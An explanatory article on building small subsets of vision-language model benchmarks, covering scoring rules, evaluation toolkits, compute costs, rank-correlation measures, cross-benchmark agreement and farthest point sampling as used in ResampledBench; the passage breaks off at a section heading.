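# Compressed benchmark subsets for evaluating vision-language models, and why one benchmark is not enough

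## What is being measured, and why does a full evaluation cost so much?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a geometry diagram and ask for an angle. In most VLMs, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors together with the question to produce the reply. Because one model handles such different tasks, developers test it on dozens of sets of questions and repeat the tests for each new version. Researchers have therefore looked for small subsets of the questions that give nearly the same result, an idea they carried over from text-only language models.

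### Items, benchmarks and scores

The basic unit is the item, which is one question with its image and a reference answer. Items come in two main formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. AI2D, a collection of school-science diagrams, is multiple-choice. For its item "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?", the model has to pick the option that reads 4. VQAv2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, is open-ended. Its item "What color is the toilet?" has no options, and the reference answer is "white". Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, quote both items because models get them right without seeing the image, a defect that anyone choosing a subset has to deal with.

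A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule, and a suite is several benchmarks run together. Some scoring rules accept only an exact match, some give partial credit for a nearly correct string, and some have another language model grade the answer. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) puts these on a common scale. A model's item score is 1 or 0 where the answer is either right or wrong, and can fall in between where the rule allows partial credit. Its score on a benchmark is the mean of its item scores, and its mean score is the mean of its benchmark scores.

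A score matrix is a table of such results, with one row per model and one column per item or benchmark. The excerpt below comes from the OpenVLM Leaderboard as of September 2025. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a continually updated report, gives the full rows.

| Model | MMStar (mixed tasks) | MMMU (exam questions) | MathVista (mathematics) | OCRBench (reading text) | Mean over all eight leaderboard benchmarks |
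|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| JT-VL-Chat-V3.0 | 82.1 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 95.0 | 79.9 |

Models can be ordered overall by their mean score. In *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki and Ozawa (2025) instead rank the models on each benchmark and average each model's ranks, weighting every benchmark equally. On the four benchmarks in the table, GPT-5 comes second, first, first and third, so its average rank is 1.75. JT-VL-Chat's is 2.0 and Gemini's is 2.25. The average rank ignores the size of the gaps between models, and it can change when a new model joins the comparison. The mean score reflects those gaps and doesn't change when a model is added, but it gives more influence to benchmarks with widely spread scores. The two methods agree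 on these four benchmarks and put Gemini last of the three, yet Gemini has the highest mean over all eight benchmarks, so the choice of benchmarks can determine the order when models are this close.

A subset is a small selection of items, or of whole benchmarks, run in place of the full suite. Retention is the share of the original items that the subset keeps, so keeping 1,000 items out of 100,000 is a retention of 1%.

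### The toolkits

Scores are comparable only if everyone obtains them in the same way, but for some years each group of VLM developers wrote its own evaluation scripts. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups that scored multiple-choice answers differently. One compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and counted the item as correct if the right option had the highest probability. The other let the model write a reply and checked whether it matched the right letter. The same model can get different scores under the two rules. Zhang and colleagues do not think either rule is best, but they think a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

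Their toolkit, lmms-eval, runs many models on many benchmarks from a single command. It uses one copy of the data and the prompt format each model requires, and it logs every output. VLMEvalKit, by Duan and colleagues, does much the same job. It stores each benchmark as a file with one line per item, containing the question, answer, image and any options. All models share a common interface, so a newly added benchmark works immediately with every existing model. If a model answers a multiple-choice item with a sentence instead of a letter, the toolkit first tries an exact match and, if that fails, can use a language model to find the closest option.

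*MME-Survey* (2024) counted more than 20 benchmarks and more than 70 models in VLMEvalKit; by 2026 it supported over 335 benchmarks and 450 models. The toolkits made the cost problem worse by making it easy to run everything. They also supplied data that can help reduce the cost, since many selection methods learn from a large matrix of scores produced by a single procedure. Suzuki and Ozawa used VLMEvalKit, while Ok and colleagues used lmms-eval, so their raw scores are not directly comparable.

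### Where the cost comes from

Suzuki and Ozawa's 26 benchmarks contain 93,996 items. The 43 benchmarks of Ok and colleagues contain 386,324, and running them all takes hundreds of GPU-hours per model. These items are spread very unevenly. VQAv2 has 214,354 of them, about 55%, while one of the smallest benchmarks has 60. Dropping VQAv2 would remove more than half the items without any careful selection, so a high percentage of items removed does not by itself show that a compression method chooses items well.

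At 300 GPU-hours, one complete run of the suite takes about three GPU-seconds per item. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) values an hour on an H100, a data-centre GPU, at $2, so the run would cost $600. The same paper puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter text model at $2.75 million. Evaluation is expensive because developers run it many times. They test intermediate versions of a model as well as the final one, and they test the results of experiments that they later abandon. According to an appendix on post-training costs in a book published by Manning, the team behind Tülu 3, another text-only model, went through on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations before it had a final recipe.

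Some safeguards against unreliable scores multiply the work again. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-option items right, and many models favour options in particular positions. VLMEvalKit therefore offers circular evaluation, in which the model sees the same item once for each rotation of the options and earns credit only if it is right every time, so a four-option item takes four runs. Random variation in a model's output is another reason to repeat a test. Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a 2026 course on post-training, reports that running one noisy coding benchmark ten times and averaging the results made it very stable, but at a correspondingly higher price.

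Each item also takes more computation than it used to. Models process text and images as tokens, which for text are roughly fragments of words. A question may take a few dozen tokens, but an image takes many more, and the number rises with resolution, so a scanned page with small print requires a lot of computation before the model starts to answer. "Thinking" models then write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, one token at a time. According to Joshi and colleagues, these chains often run past 32,000 tokens in recent models, and testing a single capability such as reading text in images, with over 100,000 items, can mean generating more than 3 billion tokens.

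That estimate is close to a worst case. It matches 100,000 items at 32,000 tokens each, as if every question produced a very long chain of reasoning. In their experiments, Joshi and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and the thinking models used about 425 tokens on average when they were right and about 1,197 when they were wrong. At those lengths, 100,000 items would need between 40 and 120 million tokens. The cap holds the averages down, and these were small models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, so the true figure for a large reasoning model presumably lies between that range and the worst case. The thinking models' wrong answers were still about 14 times as long as those of ordinary models, so many of the extra tokens went to items they failed anyway.

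It is harder to establish how much of a developer's total compute goes to evaluation. Joshi and colleagues give a figure of nearly 20% for Olmo 3, but their abstract applies it to "development compute" and their introduction only to post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a trained text predictor into a usable assistant. They cite slide 20 of a December 2025 talk by Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team. The cost section of the Olmo 3 report doesn't include the figure. There, Ettinger and colleagues write only that evaluating checkpoints takes a larger share of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models give long answers. The closest measurement in that section is for one fine-tuning stage, in which 36 hours of training were followed by about 12 hours of evaluation, model merging and checks. Together, those last three tasks took about a quarter of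 the elapsed time.

It is plausible that evaluation takes a fifth of post-training compute, though that figure rests on one slide, and it does not imply a fifth of all development. *A Full Accounting of Models GPU Use* reports that the three main post-training stages together took 6.6% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's development, and a fifth of that is between 1 and 2% of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the compute records of Moshi, a speech model, and found that evaluation took 7.2% and validation during training another 2.8%, together over 35 GPU-years. Neither Olmo 3 nor Moshi is a VLM, and image tokens could push the share up. A few per cent of a large budget is still a lot of computing, but the case for subsets probably rests more on saving time and helping groups with little hardware than on evaluation taking a fifth of all compute.

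### Comparing two rankings

To judge a subset, researchers usually rank a set of models on it, rank the same models on the full suite, and calculate how well the two orders agree. Two coefficients are common, and both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

Suppose the full suite ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and the subset ranks them A, B, D, C, E. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, starts from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

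ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

C and D have each moved by one place and the others have stayed put, so Σd² = 2. With n = 5, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead. Five models form ten pairs, and the two rankings agree on nine and disagree on one, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Kendall's τ is therefore lower for the same mistake, so a ρ from one study cannot be compared with a τ from another. Spearman's formula also squares how far each model moves in the ranking, which makes ρ more sensitive to large errors. If the subset had dropped A from first place to last and left the others in order, ρ would fall to 0 and τ only to 0.2.

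The number of models also matters. With 30 models, swapping two neighbours leaves ρ at 0.9996. A ρ of 0.96 over 30 models corresponds to a typical displacement of about two and a half places (root mean square), even though it sounds close to perfect. Neither coefficient depends on where in the ranking the errors fall, so swapping the top two models lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two, even though the top swap is often the only one a reader cares about.

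### Three things a subset can preserve

A high rank correlation (ρ) shows that a subset has kept the order of the models. Ok and colleagues explicitly aim for this by limiting the number of benchmarks and the share of items, then looking for the selection with the highest ρ. The order may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of several models is best.

Comparing a new model with a published result requires a subset that preserves absolute scores as well as rankings. Zhang and colleagues built a reduced version of lmms-eval with this in mind. They formally aim to minimise the gap between a model's average on the subset and its average on the full benchmark, and they regard pruning as safe only if scores and relative rankings both stay similar. A subset can preserve one without the other. Joshi and colleagues deliberately removed easy and uninformative items, and scores on their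 general question-answering benchmarks went from a range of 65 to 80% to a range of 10 to 65%. Such a subset may still rank the models well, but its percentages can't be compared directly with full-benchmark scores. Conversely, the three models in the leaderboard table lie within 0.2 points of one another, so a subset could estimate every mean to within half a point and still get their order wrong.

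A model's profile across abilities is harder to preserve than either. GPT-5 and JT-VL-Chat have the same mean score, 79.9, but GPT-5 is 13 points ahead on exam questions and JT-VL-Chat is 14 points ahead on reading text. GPT-5 is therefore better suited to helping with university coursework, and JT-VL-Chat to processing forms. To show this difference, a subset needs enough items of each kind, which is a much stricter requirement than having enough items in total. At 1% retention, OCRBench's 1,000 items shrink to about ten, so one answer moves the score by about ten points.

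## Can any single benchmark stand in for the rest?

If one benchmark covered everything the others test, developers could run it alone. Suzuki and Ozawa looked for such a benchmark in two ways. They trained a classifier to predict which benchmark an item came from, expecting a broad benchmark to be hard to recognise. They also measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of models follows the models' average rank over 26 benchmarks. The results conflict for AI2D, a collection of school-science diagrams. The classifier recognises its items easily, yet AI2D tracks the average rank better than any other benchmark.

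### Guessing which benchmark an item came from

The classifier experiment has a precedent in computer vision. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. As Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) recount in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, it did well above chance, and Torralba and Efros took this as a sign of bias. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, a classifier could not tell their images apart. Suzuki and Ozawa apply the same reasoning to VLM benchmarks. If a benchmark covers every domain and task, many of its items should resemble those in other benchmarks, so a classifier should often assign its items to the wrong benchmark.

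Suzuki and Ozawa used 16 multiple-choice benchmarks and 11 open-ended ones, all in VLMEvalKit's standard format. They converted each item into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when the content is similar. CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained to match pictures with captions, encoded the image, and DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model, encoded the text. They kept both encoders frozen and trained only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the joined vectors for each benchmark and picks the benchmark with the highest sum. They trained it on 1,000 items per benchmark, or on 80% of the items if a benchmark had fewer than 1,000, and tested it on held-out items. The accuracies below are averages over five runs.

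| What the classifier saw | 16 multiple-choice benchmarks | 11 open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.752 | 0.757 |
| Question | 0.540 | 0.900 |
| Answer | 0.105 | 0.893 |
| Image and question | 0.793 | 0.983 |
| Image and answer | 0.762 | 0.993 |
| Question and answer | 0.540 | 0.958 |
| Image, question and answer | 0.791 | 0.993 |

Randomly guessing which benchmark an example came from would be right about 6% of the time with 16 benchmarks and 9% with 11. The classifier is close to chance only when it sees just the answers to multiple-choice questions, which are mostly option letters. Open-ended benchmarks are recognisable from their wording alone. The classifier can identify the source from the question nine times out of ten, presumably because mathematics problems, questions about tables and questions about street scenes use different vocabularies. With the image, question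 and answer together, it makes almost no mistakes.

MMStar was the hardest benchmark for the classifier to recognise. Its curators balanced 1,500 items over 6 core abilities and 18 finer ones, and human reviewers checked that each item requires the image. The classifier still identified more than half of the items correctly, and Suzuki and Ozawa conclude that over half of MMStar is distinct from the other benchmarks. MMBench and SEEDBench, which also aim to be comprehensive, were fairly hard to recognise, while AI2D and the chart-heavy SEEDBench2+ were easy. Because the classifier could recognise a large share of every benchmark, they infer that no single one can assess the full range of a VLM's abilities. They take the classifier's mistakes as evidence that the benchmarks overlap. It assigned some OCRBench items to DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, and they trace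 this to the 50 of OCRBench's 1,000 items that come from DocVQA.

### Recognisable items can test the same ability

MMStar itself shows a problem with the inference, because its curators selected its items from existing benchmarks. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 424 came from SEEDBench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA. All of these sources except MathVista were among the classifier's other 15 multiple-choice benchmarks, so about 77% of MMStar's items came from benchmarks that the classifier had to distinguish from MMStar. If the test items were a fair sample, the classifier could not have passed one half without labelling many of these items as MMStar's own. It may have picked up the mix of topics that the curators favoured, or small differences in formatting. Either would make MMStar recognisable even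 if its items tested nothing that the source benchmarks lack.

Processing can also leave traces in images. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) reached 84.7% accuracy in identifying which of three large collections a web photograph came from, against a chance level of 33%. Saleknia and Sabokrou studied the same collections, which differ in the original size of their images. Shrinking every image to a common size leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three classifiers on the photographs, then tested them on 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in the DataComp collection, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Classifiers trained only on the difference between each image and a shrunk and re-enlarged copy reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly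 more than those trained on the photographs themselves.

However, accuracy was still 78.4% when Liu and He reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which should remove many such traces. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes classifiers given only text captions or only the output of an object detector, and those given the detector's output reached 61.9%. In response, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs by similarity of content, without using dataset labels, and the groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. That test is less decisive than it looks, since photographs may group most naturally into people, landscapes and food even if the collections contain different amounts of each. A linear classifier on the same content-based features reached 67%.

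The frozen CLIP features that Suzuki and Ozawa used may still contain traces of how the images were processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tested 47 encoders, including several versions of CLIP, for information about JPEG compression, resizing and the camera. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite it as evidence that encoders retain such information. But traces probably explain only part of the result for VLM benchmarks. A medical scan and a bar chart differ far more than two collections of web photographs do, and processing traces cannot explain 90% accuracy from the question text alone.

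Two benchmarks can differ in content and still test the same ability. OCRVQA asks about the text on book covers, while OCRBench uses a mixture of signs, documents and handwriting. Both test reading, yet the classifier easily distinguishes them, and Suzuki and Ozawa suggest that unintended selection bias may be the reason. A comprehensive benchmark would also be easy to recognise if every question used the same unusual phrasing.

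The test can also make a benchmark seem broader than it is. If someone added a copy of AI2D to the experiment under another name, the classifier could only guess between the two. AI2D would become hard to recognise and so would seem broader, even though its items had not changed.

### How closely single benchmarks follow the average

Scores give more direct evidence, because they show whether two benchmarks put the same models ahead. Written as a formula, Suzuki and Ozawa's average rank for a model Mᵢ over a set B of benchmarks is

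AvgRank(Mᵢ) = (1/|B|) Σⱼ Rank(Mᵢ, Bⱼ)

where Rank(Mᵢ, Bⱼ) is the model's place on benchmark Bⱼ and |B| is the number of benchmarks. They computed it for 27 models of roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters on 26 benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B came out best with an average rank of 3.6, and idefics-9b-instruct last with 26.0.

These averages show how far the benchmarks agree. If all 26 had put the models in the same order, the averages would be the whole numbers from 1 to 27. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, nearly every model would average about 14. The actual averages have roughly 60% of the variance they would have under full agreement. For k benchmarks whose mean pairwise correlation is r, that share equals (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so with k = 26 the mean correlation between two benchmarks is a little under 0.6. The square root of the share gives the mean correlation between a benchmark and the average,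 a little under 0.8.

A few benchmarks do much better than that. AI2D has the highest correlation with the average rank, followed by MMStar at 0.938, and the MMBench and SEEDBench series also have high correlations. Correlations are lower for ChartQA, DocVQA, OCRVQA and CRPE, a test of relations between objects. They are particularly low for GQA, which asks about everyday scenes that combine several objects and attributes. Suzuki and Ozawa suggest that AI2D does well because its diagrams require reading, reasoning and general knowledge as well as science. If so, the source of a benchmark's images does not reliably indicate the range of skills its questions require, and the classifier was responding largely to the source.

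AI2D or MMStar comes close to standing in for the rest when only a rough order of models is needed. A correlation of 0.938 over 27 models corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 places (root mean square). That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to choose among the best five.

These figures are also slightly too high because each benchmark is part of the average it is compared with, but with 26 benchmarks the effect is small. A benchmark that ranked models at random would have an expected correlation of about 0.05 with an average that included it, and removing MMStar from the average would lower its figure from 0.938 to about 0.93.

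Including a benchmark in the average it is compared with raises the correlation substantially when the average covers only a few benchmarks. Ok and colleagues sorted their 43 benchmarks into 18 categories and, over 30 models, correlated each benchmark with the mean standardised score of its category. ERQA has a correlation of 1.000 because it is alone in its category. In a category of three unrelated benchmarks, each would still correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with the mean. The three benchmarks for hallucination, the tendency to describe things that are not in the image, reach 0.683, 0.699 and 0.510. Their average of 0.63 is only slightly above 0.58, so their scores are barely related to one another.

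### What an average can hide

A benchmark could match the average almost perfectly without containing any items that test a particular ability, because a single ability has little effect on the average. Suppose a model falls from first place to last on one of Suzuki and Ozawa's 26 benchmarks and keeps its place on the others. It drops 26 places on that benchmark, but its average rank drops by only one place.

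Real models can do well on one task and badly on another. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, tested 45 openly available VLMs on 13 document tasks in five languages. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model that specialises in transcription, scored 81.8 out of 100 for copying out a page's text, the second-best result, but 19.7 for extracting named entities such as people and organisations. dots.ocr, another transcription model, scored 75.6 on the first task and 0.3 on the second, because it answers every request with a description of the page layout. General-purpose models can be uneven too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model that Gabburo and colleagues ran for comparison, came seventh overall and first in translation, but twenty-seventh at converting a page into formatted text.

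Across the 45 models, the correlation between scores on two tasks averaged 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 once Gabburo and colleagues controlled for each model's general quality. Most of the agreement between tasks therefore came from some models being better than others at nearly everything. A model that does unusually well on one task for its general quality is only slightly more likely to do so on another. These results cover document tasks and a set of models that includes transcription specialists, which presumably makes the contrast sharper than it would be among general assistants.

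General quality can produce high correlations between tests that have no input in common. Some text-only benchmarks, including the science and engineering part of MMLU, correlate very strongly with DynaMath, a visual mathematics benchmark. The highest such correlation in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) is above 0.9. A text-only test can't measure whether a model reads a diagram correctly, but it can predict DynaMath scores because models that know more mathematics also tend to do better with diagrams. If a developer damaged a model's vision encoder, the text score would stay the same and the prediction would fail.

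### Four mathematics benchmarks

In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the group that built lmms-eval) tested whether benchmarks for the same subject, mathematics, rank models similarly. They used the published results of 37 models on four visual mathematics benchmarks: MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath. They measured each benchmark's redundancy as its mean rank correlation with the other benchmarks in the domain. Leaving out the benchmark itself avoids the inflation that occurs when a benchmark is compared with an average that includes it.

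The four benchmarks agreed only modestly. MathVerse and MathVision had the highest correlations with the others, and MathVista the lowest. Ok and colleagues' later data on 30 models show a similar pattern for a slightly different set of benchmarks. MathVision correlates at 0.898 with the mean of its category, OlympiadBench at 0.848 and MathVista at 0.807. After correcting for each benchmark's own contribution to that mean, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between pairs. That is close to the agreement between any two of Suzuki and Ozawa's 26 benchmarks, so sharing a subject seems to add surprisingly little agreement, at least across these two sets of models.

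Zhang and colleagues examined MathVista's questions to find out why it stood apart. Between 30 and 40% are not mathematical in the usual sense and ask about scientific figures, charts, tables or ordinary photographs. When Zhang and colleagues removed these general questions and recalculated the rankings, MathVista's correlation with the other three benchmarks rose significantly. It rose again when they also removed questions taken from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. MathVista labels the CLEVR questions as mathematical, but Zhang and colleagues think they have little to do with mathematical ability.

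Zhang and colleagues point out that low agreement can mean either that a benchmark captures something distinct or that it contains noise unrelated to its domain. They count MathVista's general questions as noise, which is reasonable for anyone who wants a mathematics score. But reading a chart is a real ability, and a developer who wants to measure it would find the same questions useful. The experiment shows that MathVista measures at least two things and that its total score does not separate them.

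Noise in the stricter sense, from ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or too few items, also lowers correlations. Psychologists have long handled this with a quantity called reliability, the correlation that a test would have with an equivalent version of itself. The correlation that one can expect to observe between two tests is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

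If two mathematics benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.8, they will correlate at only about 0.8 even if they measure the same ability. One can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its items into random halves and comparing how each half ranks the models. A benchmark whose halves agree with each other but not with other benchmarks is measuring something different. If its halves also disagree, the low correlation may be noise. GQA's low correlation with the average rank needs this check before it is treated as evidence of a separate ability. Even if GQA is highly reliable, the low correlation could have other causes, such as a scoring rule that penalises long answers or some models having trained on similar questions.

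The choice of models matters as much as the choice of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took the 50 best and 50 worst models tested on MMBench and, within each group, correlated their results on different skills. Among the worst 50, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6, and nearly all skills correlated far more strongly than among the best 50. They explain that weak models improve at everything together as their basic abilities develop, while strong models differ in more specific ways. Part of the difference may be statistical, since strong models have similar scores and small errors can more easily reorder them. Suzuki and Ozawa's 27 models range from near the top on most benchmarks to last on almost all of them. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, so AI2D and MMStar would probably follow the average less closely among models of similar strength.

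Agreement is also modest among newer, harder tests. *OMIBench* (2026) introduces Olympiad-level problems that spread the necessary information over several images. Model rankings on these problems correlate at 0.614 with rankings on OlympiadBench, which uses single images. The comparison covers only four model families, so the exact figure is uncertain.

A benchmark that correlates weakly with the others may still be worth keeping. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 text-only models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard and estimated how many independent signals the suite contains. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the estimate by less than 0.02. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, had the weakest correlations with the others, yet removing it changed the estimate by 0.30, more than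 removing any other benchmark did. A developer who kept only the benchmarks closest to the average would have dropped IFEval first. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) applies a stricter test to 12 benchmarks by predicting each one from the other 11 combined. Some were easy to predict, and the audit treats the rest as complementary evidence. The same caution about noise applies to both studies.

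## How can a subset be chosen from the questions alone?

A small test that covers many abilities has to take items from many benchmarks. Developers can choose these items by content, meaning the image, the question and sometimes the reference answer. This method needs no earlier model results, so developers can use it on a new benchmark, and it cannot favour items that happen to suit older models. It assumes that items with similar content test similar abilities.

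### Farthest point sampling

The most common rule in this family is farthest point sampling, which tries to spread the chosen items evenly over the range of content. It works as follows:

1. Embed each item's image and text separately, then join the two vectors end to end.
2. Pick one item at random.
3. For every item not yet chosen, find the distance to its nearest chosen item.
4. Add the item for which this distance is largest, and repeat from step 3 until the subset is full.

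Written as a formula, if S is the set of items chosen so far and D is the distance between two vectors, the next item is

argmax over i not in S of [ min over j in S of D(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

Six points on a plane are enough to show the rule, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points are A(0,0), B(1,0), C(0,1), D(5,5), E(5,6) and F(10,0), and the randomly chosen starting point is A. The table gives each point's distance to its nearest chosen point.

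| Point | Only A chosen | A and F chosen | A, F and E chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| E | 7.8 | 7.8 | chosen |
| F | 10.0 | chosen | chosen |

F is farthest from A, so the rule picks it next. D is then 7.1 from both chosen points and E is 7.8 from both, so the rule adds E. The three chosen points cover all three groups, and each remaining point is 1 away from its nearest chosen point.

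The largest number in each column is called the covering radius. Finding the subset with the smallest possible radius is the k-centre problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large collections. Farthest point sampling is a shortcut that guarantees a radius at most twice the smallest possible. Each step only compares the remaining items with the newest choice, so picking 1,000 items out of 94,000 takes about 94 million comparisons, far less computation than running a VLM.

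The guarantee applies to distances, not directly to scores, so a plain average over a farthest-point subset can be wrong even when the subset covers everything. Suppose a model gets A, B and C right and D, E and F wrong. Its full score is 50%, but it scores 33% on A, E and F because the crowded corner contains half of the items and only a third of the subset. Weighting each chosen item by the number of items nearest to it (three for A, two for E, one for F) restores the 50%.

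### Outliers and encoders

F ends up in the three-item subset wherever the sampling starts, because no other item is near it. That is useful if F is the only item that tests a rare skill. But F may also be isolated because its image is corrupted or its question is garbled, and the distances look the same in both cases. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) notes that the farthest point is very likely to be an outlier, which can make the resulting clusters arbitrarily bad. In *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (2023), the algorithm instead draws at random from slightly more than z of the farthest points at each step, where z is the maximum number of outliers in the data, so there is always some chance of picking an ordinary point.

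The chosen subset also depends on the encoder, since "far" means only that the encoder gave two items very different vectors. If each item's image and text vectors are joined, the squared distance between two items is the sum of their squared image distance and squared text distance. If the image encoder produces much larger numbers than the text encoder, the text hardly affects the choice unless someone rescales the vectors first.

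Encoders can also respond more to a question's wording than to the skill it needs. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two example pairs from GPQA, a text-only set of graduate-level science questions. The first pair, about a bubble chamber and a spherical particle detector, requires the same time dilation calculation, yet the encoder puts the questions at a cosine distance of 0.55, where 0 means the vectors point the same way. The second pair describes a star with a surface temperature of 6,000 K and dark spots. One question asks about the states of atoms and the other about the star's brightness, so they need different physics, but their distance is only 0.20. Farthest point sampling would tend to keep both questions from the first pair and only one from the second, whereas a subset meant to cover different kinds of reasoning should do the opposite.

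Image vectors can also carry the processing traces described in the previous section. Even so, *A2Eval* (2026) uses joined CLIP and text vectors to sample items for tests of embodied reasoning, the kind a robot needs. Ok and colleagues instead encode the image and text together with a single model and keep one item from each cluster of similar items.

### ResampledBench

Suzuki and Ozawa applied farthest point sampling to their pool of 26 benchmarks and called the result ResampledBench. They encoded the questions with the same CLIP and DeBERTa encoders as in their classifier experiment and measured the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors. Since the classifier could use these vectors to tell the benchmarks apart, they assumed that the vectors capture differences between tasks and domains.

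They selected 1,000 of the 93,996 items, about 1%, ranked their 27 models on them and compared the result with the average rank. The random baseline gave every item in the pool the same chance of selection. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation and standard deviation over three trials. The last two rows come from a variant that first splits the benchmarks into halves by how closely each one follows the average rank.

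| Where the 1,000 items came from | Random sampling | Farthest point sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 benchmarks | 0.836 ± 0.026 | 0.969 ± 0.006 |
| The half that follows the average rank more closely | 0.964 ± 0.009 | 0.969 ± 0.002 |
| The other half | 0.701 ± 0.015 | 0.726 ± 0.019 |

The difference is large on the full pool. With 27 models, a correlation of 0.969 means a typical error of about two places in the ranking, and a correlation of 0.836 means an error of about four and a half. The ranking from the 1,000 items is also closer to the average rank than the ranking from any single benchmark, including AI2D, which has three times as many items.

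In the better half, though, the advantage is only 0.005, which is less than the variation between random trials. One thousand random items are evidently enough to rank these models well if they come from the right benchmarks, so the poor result on the full pool must depend heavily on which benchmarks supplied the items. In the worse half, farthest point sampling did worse than the best single benchmark in that half. A developer with a new suite could not copy this split, because it relies on the models' results.

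Benchmark size is a likely explanation. The average rank weights all benchmarks equally, while random sampling from the pool weights each one by its size. Suzuki and Ozawa nevertheless call their random baseline reasonable, saying that it matches the composition of the benchmarks in the average rank. GQA, which has a particularly low correlation with the average rank, has 12,578 items in the lmms-eval version. If Suzuki and Ozawa used that version, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 134 items from GQA and only 16 from MMStar, one of the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the average rank. Equal weights would give each about 38.

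A larger random sample would not solve this. As it grows, its ranking approaches the ranking by total accuracy over all 93,996 items, in which large benchmarks still dominate. That would fit Suzuki and Ozawa's finding that farthest point sampling did better than random sampling even with a tenth as many items. Farthest point sampling automatically reduces the influence of benchmark size, because thousands of similar questions fill only a small region of the space and the method takes few items from a region it has already covered. The resulting shares are still unequal, and ResampledBench includes an unusually large proportion of TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and of MM-Vet, whose questions combine several skills. Suzuki and Ozawa take this as a sign that the two benchmarks are comprehensive, but the method would also favor items that are merely unusual.

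A baseline that draws 38 or 39 items at random from each benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from weighting. If its correlation with the average rank were near 0.97, weighting would explain almost the whole gap and a developer could do without the embeddings; if it were near 0.84, the choice of individual items would explain the gap. A second control could take as many items from each benchmark as ResampledBench does but choose them at random, so that any remaining difference would be due to the items. Until someone runs these controls, the 0.969 correlation is good evidence that 1,000 items can rank this set of models, but weak evidence that the items have to be chosen by distance.

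The correlation levelled off at around 1,000 items and was slightly lower at 5,000 than at 1,000 or 2,500. Suzuki and Ozawa attribute the dip to distortions in the embedding space, which they think arise because the image and text encoders were trained separately. On their account, a small sample reflects the major differences between tasks, while a larger one starts to reflect quirks of the encoders too. The weighting of benchmarks could also contribute. If sampling continued through all 93,996 items, it would end with the same set as random sampling, and large benchmarks would dominate again. The correlation would therefore probably fall at some point, though it is unclear whether this would already show at 5,000 items. The dip is also small enough to be chance.

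Suzuki and Ozawa also used farthest point sampling to filter a single benchmark. Cutting MMStar from 1,500 items to 1,000 raised its correlation with the average rank from 0.938 to 0.956, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over three runs, and reduced the typical error from about 2.7 places to 2.3. They suggest that the filter removes unintended bias that the human curators missed. This is plausible, since the filter mostly discards items that closely resemble others. But they do not compare it with removing 500 items at random, and some random cuts would also raise the correlation. The small deviation between runs only shows that the starting item makes little difference when two thirds of the benchmark is kept.

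### LMMs-Eval Lite and selection within a benchmark

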